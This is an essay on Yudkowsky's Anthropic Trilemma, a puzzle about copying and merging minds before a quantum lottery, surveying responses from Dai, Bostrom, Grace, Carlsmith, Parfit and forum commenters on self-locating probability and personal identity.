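# Yudkowsky's Anthropic Trilemma: copying yourself before a quantum lottery

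## How the copying procedure is supposed to win the lottery

The Anthropic Trilemma is a puzzle about what people should expect to experience if a computer can copy their minds and later fuse the copies into one. It belongs to anthropic reasoning, the study of what a person may conclude from being one particular observer among many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posted it on 27 September 2009 on LessWrong, the discussion site he had founded that year. *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a procedure by which a person who runs as a computer program could apparently become almost certain to experience winning a lottery, using only a little extra computing power. Yudkowsky had no solution, so he set out five possible responses, which he called horns because each is hard to accept, and left the choice to his readers.

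Wei Dai, a cryptographer, had raised the question twelve years earlier, in a September 1997 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In *copying related probability question*, Dai (1997) imagined a volunteer who takes a sleeping pill while an experimenter flips a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of the volunteer and wakes both in identical rooms. On tails, the volunteer wakes alone. Dai asked how probable it is, on waking, that the coin landed heads, and saw two defensible answers. One is 1/2, with a 1/4 chance of being the clone, since nobody has learned anything about the coin. The other is 2/3, with a 1/3 chance of being the clone, because two of the three possible awakenings follow heads. Dai preferred 2/3. Yudkowsky (1997), replying on the list, chose 1/2 and accepted that a volunteer who then learns she is the original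 must lower her estimate of heads to 1/3.

These are self-locating probabilities, the chances of being one particular observer among several who cannot tell which one they are. Philosophers now usually get the 2/3 from the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses that contain more observers like oneself. The 1/2 comes from the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which treats oneself as randomly selected from the observers a hypothesis contains.

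Within a day Dai had also thought of making the clones temporary. Hal Finney, another member of the list, had pointed out that six heads in a row happen only once in 64 tries but leave 64 people who remember them. Dai (1997) replied by supposing that the experimenter kills every clone at the end. He thought this should not change the probabilities, yet it changes the long-run frequencies. Maloney (1999), on another mailing list, revived a later puzzle of Dai's in which the subject is copied only after seeing the coin. Her chance of having seen heads seemed to be 1/2 before the duplication and 2/3 after it, though nobody's memory of the coin had changed. The lottery puzzle combines temporary copies with that shift in probability and uses enormous numbers.

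### Copies, branches and measure

A program can be copied by stopping it, duplicating it and starting both copies. Suppose a person is copied this way, and one of the two resulting people will see red and the other green. An outsider can predict with certainty that someone will see red and someone will see green. The person about to be copied can also ask which colour she will see, and Yudkowsky took the natural answer to be red or green with 50% probability each. Expecting to have a particular experience oneself, as opposed to predicting that someone will have it, is called subjective anticipation.

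Quantum physics may already do something similar to everyone. The theory gives each possible outcome of a measurement a number, called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of seeing an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. Knight (2019) explains in *Killing Science Fiction* that, on the many-worlds view, an observer who reads the instrument ends up in a combination of states, one for each reading. Every outcome happens in its own branch, and the squared size of its amplitude is the branch's weight, or measure. After a fair quantum coin toss, half of a person's measure goes into each branch, so she should expect heads with probability 1/2. Nobody knows why expectation should follow measure.

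Knight mentions all this while arguing that no one can copy a conscious state. He claims that each such state carries a unique history of quantum measurements, so no machine could duplicate it and no digital computer could host it. If he is right, the copying step in the lottery scheme is impossible. The post assumes the opposite. A program's state is a string of bits, and any suitable machine can hold the same string whatever the history of its atoms.

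### The recipe

The player buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, where a quantum event picks the number, so on the many-worlds view every ticket wins in some branch. She leaves instructions with the computer she runs on, then suspends her program just before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes her up. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough to read "You won!" on a screen. Then it suspends the copies, merges them into a single program and runs it.

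To merge two copies, the computer compares them bit by bit. Where a pair of bits matches, it writes that bit into the merged program, but if any pair differs, it deletes the whole program. Changing any bit of either original would therefore leave no merged program, so the result depends equally on both originals, and neither has the better claim to be the survivor. That would not be true if the computer switched off all the copies but one. The deletion rule also requires the copies to have the same inputs and the same thoughts throughout the ten seconds.

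Yudkowsky put the odds against winning at a billion to one. For the sake of the puzzle, he also assumed that three copies have three times as much experience as one. Each copy therefore adds to what he called the weight of experience, which is how much an experience counts in deciding what to expect. The weight of each outcome is its probability multiplied by the number of copies who experience it.

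| Moment | Weight of winning | Weight of losing | Share of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any copying | 10⁻⁹ | about 1 | about one in a billion |
| During the ten seconds | 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 | about 1 | 1,000/1,001, or 99.9% |
| After the merge | 10⁻⁹ | about 1 | about one in a billion |

If the chance of winning is *p* and the computer runs *N* copies on a win, the winners' share is *pN* / (*pN* + 1 − *p*). A billion copies would give the player only even odds, which is why the procedure uses a trillion. With *p* = 1/2 and *N* = 2, the formula gives the 2/3 that Dai preferred in 1997.

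The trouble is in the last row. During the ten seconds nearly all of the player's weight sits with people who are reading "You won!". The merged program that starts up afterwards remembers reading it, and has no way of telling how many processors it runs on now or ran on before. Nothing in her experience takes the win away from her. Yet by the arithmetic, winning has shrunk back to one part in a billion. The five horns, in Yudkowsky's order, are these:

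1. The trick works, and anyone with some spare computing power can steer their own subjective future into chosen branches, undetectably to everybody else.
2. Subjective expectations do not combine as probabilities do, so that one can expect to win after five seconds, expect to have lost after fifteen, and still expect that a win, once seen, will last.
3. There is no personal future to anticipate, and no meaningful sense in which a person can expect to be herself in five seconds rather than Britney Spears.
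4. Extra physical copies of an experience do not increase its weight.
5. Quantum branching, the only kind of splitting anyone has lived through, keeps total measure constant and so avoids the problem, but it is unclear how similar rules could govern computer processors.

Yudkowsky kept the word "trilemma" because he doubted that the fourth horn changes anything.

### Do more copies mean more experience?

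The middle row of the table depends on the trillionfold multiplication, which doesn't occur under the fourth horn. On that view, a trillion identical programs running in lockstep share one experience, so the weight of winning never rises above 10⁻⁹ and the player should expect to lose throughout. Yudkowsky resists this tempting answer mainly because of Boltzmann brains.

A Boltzmann brain is an observer with false memories, formed by a random fluctuation of matter and usually lasting no more than a moment. It is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested that the orderly universe might itself be a chance fluctuation in a larger chaos. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, explains that according to some theories cosmologists take seriously, the universe is so large that just about any finite arrangement of matter forms repeatedly by chance. Those arrangements include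 brains in exactly the same state as any given reader's, with the same apparent memories.

If the number of copies makes no difference, then in a universe where every possible experience occurs somewhere, an experience that occurs once counts for as much as one that occurs a billion times. Seeing a page stay put has no more weight than seeing it dissolve into static, and there are vastly more kinds of static than kinds of page, so nobody would have grounds for expecting the next second to be orderly. In *Forcing Anthropics*, written about three weeks before the trilemma, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a friend who keeps correctly predicting that the sky will not turn into green pumpkins and explode. Someone who refuses to count copies is unimpressed by each success, since somebody was bound to have an orderly experience. Yudkowsky found no strict contradiction in this attitude, but he thought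 it meant giving up all science and induction. The obvious reply is that most observers like oneself live in orderly regions, but that reply depends on counting observers.

However, in the large cosmologies Elga describes, the vast majority of beings in a given subjective state are Boltzmann brains, so it seems that someone who counts copies should take seriously the idea of being one. A commenter under *Forcing Anthropics* therefore thought the post had the argument reversed, since people who ignore numbers have no reason to worry about how many brains the chaos produces. The argument is still a problem for the fourth horn, because it removes the usual explanation of why orderly experience is evidence for an orderly world. But assuming that copies count restores that explanation only in a universe where ordinary observers are the majority.

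The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had joined the 1997 discussion, had already defended the assumption at length in *Quantity of experience* (2006), which asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. He called these answers Duplication and Unification, and argued for Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. In an infinite universe, where chance produces every possible brain state somewhere, nobody could cause any pain, since it would exist anyway. His other main argument is a simpler version of the one about Boltzmann brains. Suppose the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin. In a universe that contains every possible observation, a few deluded or unlucky observers will read 3.1. Readings of 2.7 are evidence for the true value because they are far more common,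 but under Unification each exact experience occurs only once, so neither reading is more common than the other.

Unification also makes experience depend on things very far away. Bostrom noted that someone's brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain anywhere has been in, and stop at 10:34.

These are good reasons to think that a trillion copies have more experience than one. But Bostrom set questions of personal identity aside, and the recipe also requires that a person about to be copied should divide her expectations between winning and losing in proportion to the amount of experience on each side. One commenter under *The Anthropic Trilemma* accepted the copies but rejected this step. In his view, the player has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing a win, and if she does win, she will be one of a trillion people seeing it. Yudkowsky's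 own answer in 1997 was similar, in that he settled the odds of the coin first and then divided them among the copies.

Yudkowsky thought the fourth horn might not block the trick, even for someone willing to accept its other consequences. Each of the trillion copies could see a slightly different scene, say with a different number in the corner of the screen, so the rule that identical copies count once would not apply to them. Each copy could then forget its number. The programs would converge to the same state and the computer would merge them as before, so for a few seconds the player would have been a trillion different people who all became the same future self. This requires a mind that can forget a detail without leaving a trace, which human brains probably cannot do, but a program could be designed to do it.

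To resist this, a defender of the fourth horn would have to say how much two copies must differ to count as two people, and the commenters disagreed about that. One held that a single bit is enough, since a person might have decided to become a Sufi if the bit was 0 and a Mennonite if it was 1. Another replied that if later processing erases the bit, the two are functionally one person again.

In the same thread, Silas Barta offered a more principled way of counting that tied experience to mutual information, meaning how much the state of one thing reveals about another. Copies on a computer share all their memories and inputs, so together they amount to one being's experience. This doesn't apply to a chance duplicate in a far galaxy, because nobody here knows where it is. Yudkowsky restated the idea as counting only *causally distinct* copies. Copying a program would then create no new people,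 while a duplicate that formed spontaneously far away would count as a new person, and real people could outweigh Boltzmann brains. The fourth horn would then rule out the lottery trick without giving up induction. Yudkowsky called the idea progress, but immediately asked about causally distinct processes that split, see different details and merge by forgetting. Barta was still working through the formalism.

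The term "causally distinct" leaves unclear where one process becomes two. Yudkowsky had raised this problem in *Where Physics Meets Experience* (2008), a story about imaginary creatures called Ebborians, whose brains are like thick sheets of paper. They reproduce by splitting down their thickness, so it is hard to say at what moment one Ebborian becomes two people.

Bostrom's paper answers most of the question of when one stream of experience becomes two. He imagined a computer made of copper wire running a conscious program, and split the wires lengthwise in stages. Drawing an imaginary plane down the middle of a wire changes nothing, but inserting a sheet of insulation there does, even if no current was crossing the plane. A blockage in the upper half would previously have sent current around through the lower half, whereas the insulated halves can respond separately to different inputs.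 Bostrom placed the doubling of experience at this stage, not at the later one when the halves are moved apart. Redundancy alone is not enough on this account. A machine with every logic gate doubled still has one stream of experience if the outputs of each pair merge before reaching the next pair.

But the insulation may be thin and the components unreliable. Bostrom considered a computer whose gates give the right output 99% of the time and which, by luck, completes a run without an error. As the gates get less reliable, the machine goes from running the program to mimicking it by pure chance, with no sensible place to draw a line between the two. He concluded that the quantity of experience falls smoothly with the gates' reliability. A machine might have 0.85 of a mind, and the experience would feel exactly the same from the inside. If so, the multiplier in the lottery need not be a whole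 number, and counting programs is only a rough guide to it.

Asked in 2013 whether his views on the trilemma had changed, Yudkowsky said he increasingly suspected, but was not yet convinced, that a computer made of twice as much material has twice as much person inside. He reasoned that there is no exact point at which splitting a flat computer creates a separate causal process, and that the rule would behave rather like the Born probabilities. Under this rule, splitting a thick brain into two thin ones would divide the person without adding anything, much as a quantum event divides measure. Bostrom, by contrast, holds that a thicker wire makes no difference until someone insulates its halves. The lottery player's procedure would still work under Yudkowsky's rule if her trillion copies ran on extra hardware, and he did not present the rule as a solution.

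Another participant objected that a program could not detect whether its hardware had been doubled. It has no counter that records how real it is, so a person running on doubled hardware would think and say exactly what she would have otherwise. He preferred to count any number of identical copies as one until they diverge. Someone asked why he didn't go further and say that one copy is the same as none, since an abstract computation cannot detect whether any machine is running it. The objector answered that an algorithm can at least detect that *some* algorithm is perceiving what it perceives, which would distinguish one copy from none but not one copy from a trillion.

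## Whether you can expect to win and then expect to have lost

The player now has two figures for winning, 99.9% during the ten seconds and one in a billion afterwards, and she needs some way of connecting them. The ordinary tool for this is the total probability rule. The chance of an event equals its chance given some condition, times the chance of that condition, plus the same product for the case where the condition fails. Here the event is having won at fifteen seconds, after the merge, and the condition is seeing a win at five:

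P(win at 15) = P(win at 15 | win at 5) × P(win at 5) + P(win at 15 | loss at 5) × P(loss at 5)

The vertical bar means "given". The first conditional chance is 1 because nobody who reads "You won!" later finds that she has lost, and the other is 0 because nobody who loses later turns out to have won. The sum is 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999. But simply counting weight at fifteen seconds gives 10⁻⁹, which is almost a billion times smaller.

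On the first horn, the player should expect, with probability 0.999, to see the win and then go on having won, with the money in her account. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky called this "anthropic psychic powers" and was reluctant to believe in them. Nobody else could detect these powers, because the copying doesn't change how often tickets win, and her friends watch her lose in all but a billionth of the measure.

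One of the post's commenters noticed that she would keep her advantage even if everybody did the same. Suppose a billion people play, each with a different ticket, so that every branch has exactly one winner. While the copies are running, each branch contains a trillion copies of its winner and about a billion losers. Winners are then 99.9% of everyone, and each player can expect to be one, though in a different branch from all the others. The public record would still look like that of an ordinary lottery. Another commenter pointed out that even if the powers are real, you should expect other people to report that they aren't, and someone added that they would report having tried the trick and failed. No shared experiment could therefore ever support the first horn, though this doesn't refute it.

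A more serious difficulty is that the total probability rule only requires the two figures to agree. The player could also satisfy it by starting from one in a billion at fifteen seconds and working back to one in a billion at five. Anyone who takes the first horn has to explain why the count made during those ten seconds, rather than the one made afterwards, should determine both figures.

When Yudkowsky put the problem to Nick Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that the player should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This is the second horn. It treats the two moments alike, but it means giving up the total probability rule, which Yudkowsky didn't want to do either.

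One commenter defended Bostrom's answer with a slightly different story, in which each copy has a serial number and all but one are killed instead of merged. Each copy then has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the one whose number the survivor remembers, although the survivor is certain to remember a win. So each copy contributes only a trillionth of what comes later, and the temporary weight of 1,000 shrinks back to 1,000 × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁹. Another participant objected that merging feels like nothing, so someone who has just seen herself win should expect to go on seeing the evidence. The defender replied that she can be certain of this only because she knows that all the other copies remember winning too. This reply explains why the weight falls, but it leaves the conditional chance at 1, so the rule still fails.

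### Quantum branches divide their measure

The fifth horn is based on the observation that the conflict never arises with quantum branching. Suppose that the winning branch, with its measure of 10⁻⁹, splits into a trillion equal parts inside a quantum computer. Each part has a measure of 10⁻⁹ / 10¹² = 10⁻²¹, and together they still have 10⁻⁹. Running the split backwards merges them again. This is possible in principle while the parts remain coherent, meaning that they can still interfere with one another because they haven't left different traces in their surroundings. Winning therefore has a measure of 10⁻⁹ before, during and after the split, and the total probability rule gives 1 × 10⁻⁹ + 0 × (1 − 10⁻⁹) = 10⁻⁹.

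This only works if observers weight branches by their measure instead of counting them. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, illustrate the difference with two particles. Alice's device measures the first, which is equally likely to come out "up" or "down", but she doesn't look at the result. If it is "up", Bob's device measures the second, again with even chances. After Alice's measurement there are two branches, one of them "up" for her particle. After Bob's there are three, two of them "up" for hers. If Alice counted branches, she would have to raise the probability of "up" from 1/2 to 2/3 because Bob's device measured a different particle. If she weights them by measure, the two "up" branches get 1/4 each, so the probability stays at 1/2.

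Nobody in this debate thinks that counting branches gives the right predictions, but they disagree about what kind of mistake it is. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) cites a proof by the philosopher David Wallace that naive branch counting conflicts with the axioms of probability. Sebens and Carroll don't think it is inconsistent, but they reject it because they think changes in the surroundings shouldn't affect the probabilities of results on Alice's device. In their view, the total probability rule used this way constrains how beliefs change over time, and a person can break it without holding contradictory beliefs at any one moment. If they are right, Bostrom's answer isn't contradictory either, though it may still be wrong.

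Yudkowsky couldn't see how copies on a computer could obey the quantum rule, because the total number of processors can change and an operator can move them from one set of minds to another. Suppose ten processors run the player and ten run her neighbour, and the operator moves five of the neighbour's to the player. If weight goes with the processors, the player gains weight from someone she has no connection with, and buying more machines would create weight from nothing. Otherwise, something else has to determine how much weight each mind has.

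A commenter suggested, in effect, that a copy's weight might depend on its ancestry. Copies that branch off an existing stream of experience would divide its weight between them, as quantum branches do, while an unconnected stream would add new weight. This would block the lottery trick without making numbers irrelevant in a large universe, as the fourth horn does. But then two people in exactly the same state, on exactly the same hardware, could have very different weights because of how they came to exist. Sebens and Carroll's approach instead weights branches by measure but counts copies equally, because a strengthened form of the principle from which they derive the Born rule makes every ordinary copy of an observer equally probable.

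### Whether merging kills anyone

The weight disappears at the merge, and some commenters thought Yudkowsky had passed over that step too quickly. One argued that merging *N* people into one destroys *N* − 1 of them. Even in a symmetrical merge, each can contribute only 1/*N* of the result. On this view, the player would almost certainly wake up to a win and almost certainly die ten seconds later.

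If so, the chance of still having won at fifteen seconds, given a win at five, falls from 1 to one in a trillion. Her overall chance of being alive as a winner is then about 0.999 × 10⁻¹², and her chance of being alive as a loser is about 0.001. If she survives, the probability that she won is about one in a billion, the same as without copying. Another participant agreed that the trilemma dissolves if nobody can do the merge without killing people.

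But it isn't clear that anybody dies. Someone running on a computer with needlessly large wires could lose half of the computer's atoms without noticing, and one commenter thought that merging synchronised copies is equivalent, since it combines the parts and discards the spares. His opponent answered that a duplicate could have gone on to live a separate life and now won't. That is a real loss, but it's hard to say whose, because the survivor depends equally on every copy and so no copy is more dead than the rest.

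The player could also avoid the question by spending the prize on computing equipment and keeping all the copies running in lockstep forever, as one commenter proposed. The winners' share then stays at 99.9%, the total probability rule also gives 99.9%, and the second half of Bostrom's answer no longer applies. The commenter asked whether this was an uncontroversial way of winning the lottery. It isn't, because copying causes the conflict even without merging.

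### Katja Grace's smaller lottery

Katja Grace showed this in 2011 with a smaller example, a lottery with even odds. Win or lose, the player first wakes for ten seconds as one person and then goes back to sleep. She next wakes as four copies if she won, or as one person if she lost.

Grace compared two principles. "Follow-the-crowd" is her name for Yudkowsky's assumption that multiplying your experience in some future makes you more likely to experience that future. Four of the five people at the second waking are winners, so under this principle the player should expect to be a winner then with a probability of 80%. The "blatantly obvious principle" is the total probability rule applied to one's own future. The player has an even chance of winning at the first waking, and a winner stays a winner, so her chance at the second is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 50%. The principles treat the lottery itself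 in the same way but differ on the copying, where the total probability rule divides the player's expectation among the four copies and follow-the-crowd gives each of them the full amount.

Grace thought that both were approximations to better principles, and that the right way to fix them depends on what happens to a person's future when that person is copied.

Perhaps the player's future is a single thread, which takes one path at every fork. She then has a 1/2 chance of following the losing path and a 1/8 chance of becoming each of the four winners, so her total chance of winning is 1/2. The other copies are real people who remember her life, but they aren't her future. Grace compared them to copies with green underpants when you know that you are, and will remain, the one in red. Making more people in green in one outcome gives you no reason to expect that outcome. In the original lottery,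 each winning copy has a 10⁻²¹ chance of being the player's future, so a trillion of them have a total chance of 10⁻⁹, as in the quantum case. A commenter under Grace's post couldn't imagine what, other than a trail of magical pixie dust, would make one copy the real continuation when another has the same memories and experiences.

A person might instead continue as all of her copies. On Grace's second account, the player has an even chance of waking up as all four winners at once, and it would be wrong for her to think that she is 80% likely to wake up as a single winner. The total probability rule still holds, but it needs an amendment because a winner is certain to become all four copies, rather than having a 25% chance of becoming each.

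Grace's remaining suggestion rescues Bostrom. If the player's question about winning really means "what proportion of my future selves at that time will be winners?", follow-the-crowd answers it correctly. The total probability rule also holds, provided that she applies it to the people who exist at the later time:

P(win at 15) = P(win at 15 | win in one's past) × P(win in one's past) + P(win at 15 | loss in one's past) × P(loss in one's past)

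The original formula used the chance of winning at five seconds, calculated among the people awake then. This one uses the chance that a person awake at fifteen seconds has a win in her past. The two chances are equal only if the number of copies doesn't change in between. In Grace's lottery, four of the five people at the second waking have a win in their past, so the sum is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 80%. In the original lottery, the merge has removed the extra copies, so the chance is 10⁻⁹ and the sum is 1 × 10⁻⁹ + 0 × (1 − 10⁻⁹) = 10⁻⁹.

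| What the player's future is | Grace's lottery, second waking | Original lottery, at 5 seconds | Original lottery, at 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single thread | 50% | one in a billion | one in a billion |
| All of her copies | 50%, as four winners | one in a billion, as a trillion winners | one in a billion |
| A share of future selves | 80% | 99.9% | one in a billion |

If expectations are shares of this kind, Bostrom's answer breaks no law of probability, because the 99.9% and the one in a billion describe two different populations. But the player can then no longer use these figures to predict what will happen to her. She expects to win and then to have lost, though nobody in the story goes from one to the other.

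Shares can still be useful, as an exchange under Yudkowsky's post shows. A commenter imagined creatures who split in two whenever a random event doubles their resources. The event happens in half of the branches, but those branches contain two thirds of the descendants, so he thought the creatures would evolve to give it a probability of 2/3. Somebody objected that they would then accept a bet that costs them 2 if the event fails and pays 1 if it happens, which loses an average of 0.5. Someone replied that the loss disappears if each of the two descendants collects 1. A share of future selves is thus a good guide to bets that pay every copy separately, but not to bets that pay only once, as a lottery does.

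Grace didn't choose between the three accounts. She thought Yudkowsky's problem seems puzzling because it mixes two of them, counting copies as though the player were many people while assuming that the player continues as only one.

### What the copies should believe when they wake

Grace's most useful claim is that what you should expect beforehand can differ from what a later copy should believe. Before her lottery, the player should think she has a 50% chance of winning. A person at the second waking who doesn't know the result should think it 80% likely that she has won. On the single-thread account these don't conflict, because "you" has changed meaning. Most people at the second waking are not the future self of the person who bought the ticket, and any of them who learned that she was that future self would go back to 50%. Similarly, you are more likely to come from a large family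 than from a small one, but it doesn't follow that you'll have many children.

The claim holds up if a thousand people play. About 500 win and become 2,000 copies, and the other 500 lose. If all thousand players say beforehand that they will win, half are right. If all 2,500 people who wake up the second time guess that they have won, 80% are right. Both probabilities match the frequencies, and they differ because they describe different groups. This also deals with the worry about Boltzmann brains. To avoid it, an observer only has to think she is *now* more likely to be in a world with many people like her, which doesn't mean her future will take her to such a world.

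The explanation is harder to accept if all the copies are equally the player's future. She then knows that she will be each of the copies that exist, and that every one of them will wake up 80% confident of having won, yet she must stay at 50% herself. Grace answers that "you" means a single future copy at the second waking, who doesn't know which group she is in. This usage is consistent, but it gives up the natural idea that a person should already believe whatever she knows she will reasonably come to believe.

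Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, reached a similar view in 2021 while comparing the two main rules for self-locating probability. He imagined a boulder rolling towards a puppy. A bystander, the only person in the world, resolves that unless the boulder swerves, she will press a button that creates a trillion other people. If she follows the Self-Sampling Assumption and counts those people among the observers she might have been, she should expect the boulder to swerve, because otherwise she would be a very atypical observer. Carlsmith regarded this as a belief in telekinesis that she would hold in advance and could act on.

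Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the nearest equivalent is a machine that makes a trillion copies of the bystander in sealed white rooms if the boulder *does* swerve. Before she enters a room, she should expect the puppy to die. Inside, she should think the boulder swerved, because nearly all the people in her position exist only if it did. If the copies then merge into one, the person who comes out should expect to find the puppy dead. Carlsmith said the same about Yudkowsky's lottery. The beliefs rise and fall as Bostrom described, but each applies only at the time someone holds it, and the player never predicts beforehand that she will win.

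He admitted that this is awkward, because the bystander can foresee that the person in the room will become extremely confident of something that very probably didn't happen. She might want to leave a note in the room telling herself not to believe it. Carlsmith replied that the note would help the original person but mislead a trillion copies in the unlikely case where the boulder swerved. Whether she should leave it depends on whose beliefs she wants to be accurate. In the lottery, a note that reads "you have lost" would be wrong only once in a billion plays, but it would then mislead a trillion people, an average of 1,000 per play. Without the note, if everyone who wakes up assumes that she has won, the average is about one.

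In a 2024 essay with Miller on quantum immortality, the idea that an observer always continues in some branch where she survives, Alexey Turchin argued that the trilemma is a dilemma. Either people can manipulate what they will observe, or something is wrong with probability updating or with the continuity of consciousness. This groups the second and third horns together as alternatives to the first. It is a fair summary for someone who thinks that having more copies of yourself in an outcome should make you expect that outcome more. But Grace's single thread rejects that assumption and keeps both continuity and ordinary probability updating.

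Turchin objected to views of that kind, which make identity depend on the path a person took as well as her present state. If a computer makes ten copies of someone at once, she has a 1/10 chance of being each. If it makes each copy from the one before, her expectation halves at every step, so her chance of being the last is only 1/1,024. Two copies in exactly the same state could therefore have very different chances of being her future, and examining them would not reveal the difference. Turchin called this a hidden variable in self-locating probabilities, though he thought ignoring the path has strange consequences too. For the lottery player, the order of copying affects only how likely she is to become each particular winner, and her total chance of becoming a winner stays at one in a billion.

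## Whether there is a personal future to anticipate

Grace's accounts differ over where the thread of a person's experience goes when a computer copies that person. In *Eliezer’s Anthropic Trilemma*, she called this thread "purported" and left open whether it goes anywhere. On the third horn of the trilemma, it goes nowhere because no such thread exists.

*The Anthropic Trilemma* explains the idea using the pop singer Britney Spears. Five seconds from now, there will be a man who remembers being Yudkowsky and a woman who remembers being Spears. Today's Yudkowsky is a third person, and on this view it is meaningless to say that he continues as the man rather than the woman. The man's experiences are very similar to his and arise from them, but nothing else connects the two. The lottery player can know in advance that in a billionth of the measure a trillion people will briefly read "You won!",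 and that in the rest one person will read that she lost. There is no further fact about which of these people she will be.

Yudkowsky saw two problems with denying a personal future. First, selfishness, in the sense of caring about your own future experiences, would be incoherent. People would have to treat their neighbours well because they'd have as much reason to anticipate their neighbours' experiences as their own, rather than out of kindness. Second, a selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear, because somebody else would hit the ground. Yudkowsky didn't think he could do that. He admitted that evolution might explain his reluctance, but he was already confused about which physical processes experience anything. Flatly denying continuity wouldn't make him less confused, and he said it would feel like a "fake reduction".

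The drawbacks of denying a personal future aren't quite consistent with each other. If nothing special ties you to your later self, you should care about that person and a stranger equally, but you could care a lot about both or not at all about either. Only the second attitude removes the reason not to throw yourself off a cliff. The commenter Z_M_Davis, who accepted the third horn, joked that he doesn't throw himself off cliffs for very roughly the same reason that he doesn't throw other people off them.

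### Selfishness without a thread

Davis and several others denied that the third horn rules out selfishness. The later Yudkowsky is far more like the present one than any stranger is, so a selfish Yudkowsky can care about people who resemble him that much. Davis described a person as a specific combination of memories, personality traits and habits of thought, and selfishness as caring only about whoever has that combination. How close the match must be depends on what you count as yourself. This is a preference about what happens in the world, and it is coherent whether or not anything else connects one moment of a person's life to the next.

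Another commenter argued instead that, of all the "blobs of protoplasm" that will exist in five minutes, you care especially about the one that is causally connected to you in a certain way. You don't choose which kind of connection matters, because natural selection probably fixed it, and so nobody can talk himself out of being afraid of cliffs. Someone else added that creatures that had evolved among transporters that take a body apart and rebuild it elsewhere would step into them without fear.

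According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, people usually assume that special concern for a future person is justified only if that person will be oneself. Derek Parfit (1984) rejected this assumption in *Reasons and Persons*, partly because of a case in which he divides. If surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and he has no better claim to be one than the other. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* explain that, on his view, it may be best to say that he is neither, although he has every relation that matters in survival to each of them. He called what matters Relation R, meaning psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, it can hold between one person and two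 later people. In *The indeterminacy of identity*, Parfit (1993) called questions about identity in such cases "empty". Yudkowsky knew this work, and in an earlier post, *Timeless Identity*, he criticised one of Parfit's arguments but praised the discussion as a whole. Relation R combines the resemblance and the causes that the commenters appealed to, and it shows that someone can stop looking for the "real" continuation and still care about the future in a special way. But it doesn't determine how the lottery player should divide her expectations among a trillion and one people who all stand in that relation to her.

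Resemblance and causal descent usually identify the same person, but not after someone is copied. A commenter imagined that somebody duplicates him and tells both copies that one of them is about to go over a cliff. The copies have the same memories and character, so if selfishness is concern for people like oneself, neither should much mind which of them falls. But surely each would hope it was the other. One defender of the third horn admitted he would have this instinct but thought it was wrong. Another said he would be indifferent if he believed the copy was genuine, though he couldn't imagine any evidence that would convince him.

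Causal descent gives a more natural answer. Once the copies exist, each will have its own later self, so each has a selfish reason to hope that the other falls. But the lottery player has to form her expectations before the copying, when all the copies are equally her descendants.

### What caring cannot change

Yudkowsky replied by supposing that he could decide which later people count as himself. He might then choose to care about and plan for only the versions of himself who win the lottery. The next day he would look at the losing numbers and wonder what had gone wrong. A critic answered that he was free to redefine himself as a lottery winner, just as he could redefine "ham sandwich" to mean a steel beam and expect it to hold up hundreds of pounds. But that "ham sandwich" would no longer be delicious, and the "Yudkowsky" who wins would probably no longer be someone Yudkowsky identifies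 with.

Yudkowsky thought the failure of such a resolution was a problem for anyone who says personal continuity is only a matter of what we care about. Suppose he resolves to be only the person who sees a quantum coin land heads. Half of his measure still goes into the tails branch. After a hundred flips, the people who have seen only heads have 0.5¹⁰⁰ of the original measure, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Nearly everyone who remembers making the resolution will have seen plenty of tails. Someone objected that these people's opinions shouldn't matter, since he had specified that they weren't him. He answered that if he jumped off a cliff and decided not to care about hitting the ground, he would still hit the ground. Some rule seems to govern what he sees next, whatever he cares about, and he wanted to know how it works.

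This is a good answer to someone who thinks we can choose who we will be, but the more careful defenders of the third horn didn't think that. If natural selection fixed the connection that matters, nobody can change it by making a resolution. These defenders would also predict exactly the same people after the hundred flips, with the same memories and the same complaints, so the flips don't show that a continuing self links the person who made the resolution to the people who see tails.

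The third horn doesn't settle how to weigh experiences. Davis claimed that once we know how much of each kind of experience will occur at each time, nothing is left to be confused about. But "how much" is the weight of experience, which is what the lottery puzzle is about. Yudkowsky said his coin example was really about the weight of experiences at one moment, not continuity between moments, and he asked why the same arguments shouldn't abolish weight as well. If they did, there would be no reason to expect a mixture of heads and tails. If they don't, the player still has to know whether a trillion winning copies outweigh one loser. Another participant complained that the third horn gives no probabilities for what you will experience in five seconds, though people still have to plan for their own futures.

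A commenter who shared Yudkowsky's unease compared the argument to the one about free will. The claim that there is no free will because physics governs the brain isn't false, the commenter said, but it doesn't explain what a brain does when it makes a choice, or why people so dislike a causal answer. A defender of the third horn welcomed the comparison. In both debates, he said, one side describes the world as we have every reason to believe it is, and the other can't say how it would differ if free will or personal continuity existed. He added that explaining the feeling might be interesting, but had little to do with whether the feeling was about anything real.

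He is right that a strong feeling of continuity is poor evidence for a thread. But a successful account of free will would explain why we feel that we choose, and nobody in the discussion explained in as much detail why we ask what we will see next. Yudkowsky accepted that his question must be a wrong question, since it can't be answered, but he didn't think this meant there was no question.

### A red room and a green room

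The defenders also faced a more uncomfortable test. A computer copies you once. One of the two resulting people, chosen at random, wakes up in a red room and will be tortured for fifty years. The other wakes up in a green room and will get a speck of dust in the eye. Both wait ten minutes first. How afraid are you before the copying, and does the fear change when you see the colour of the room?

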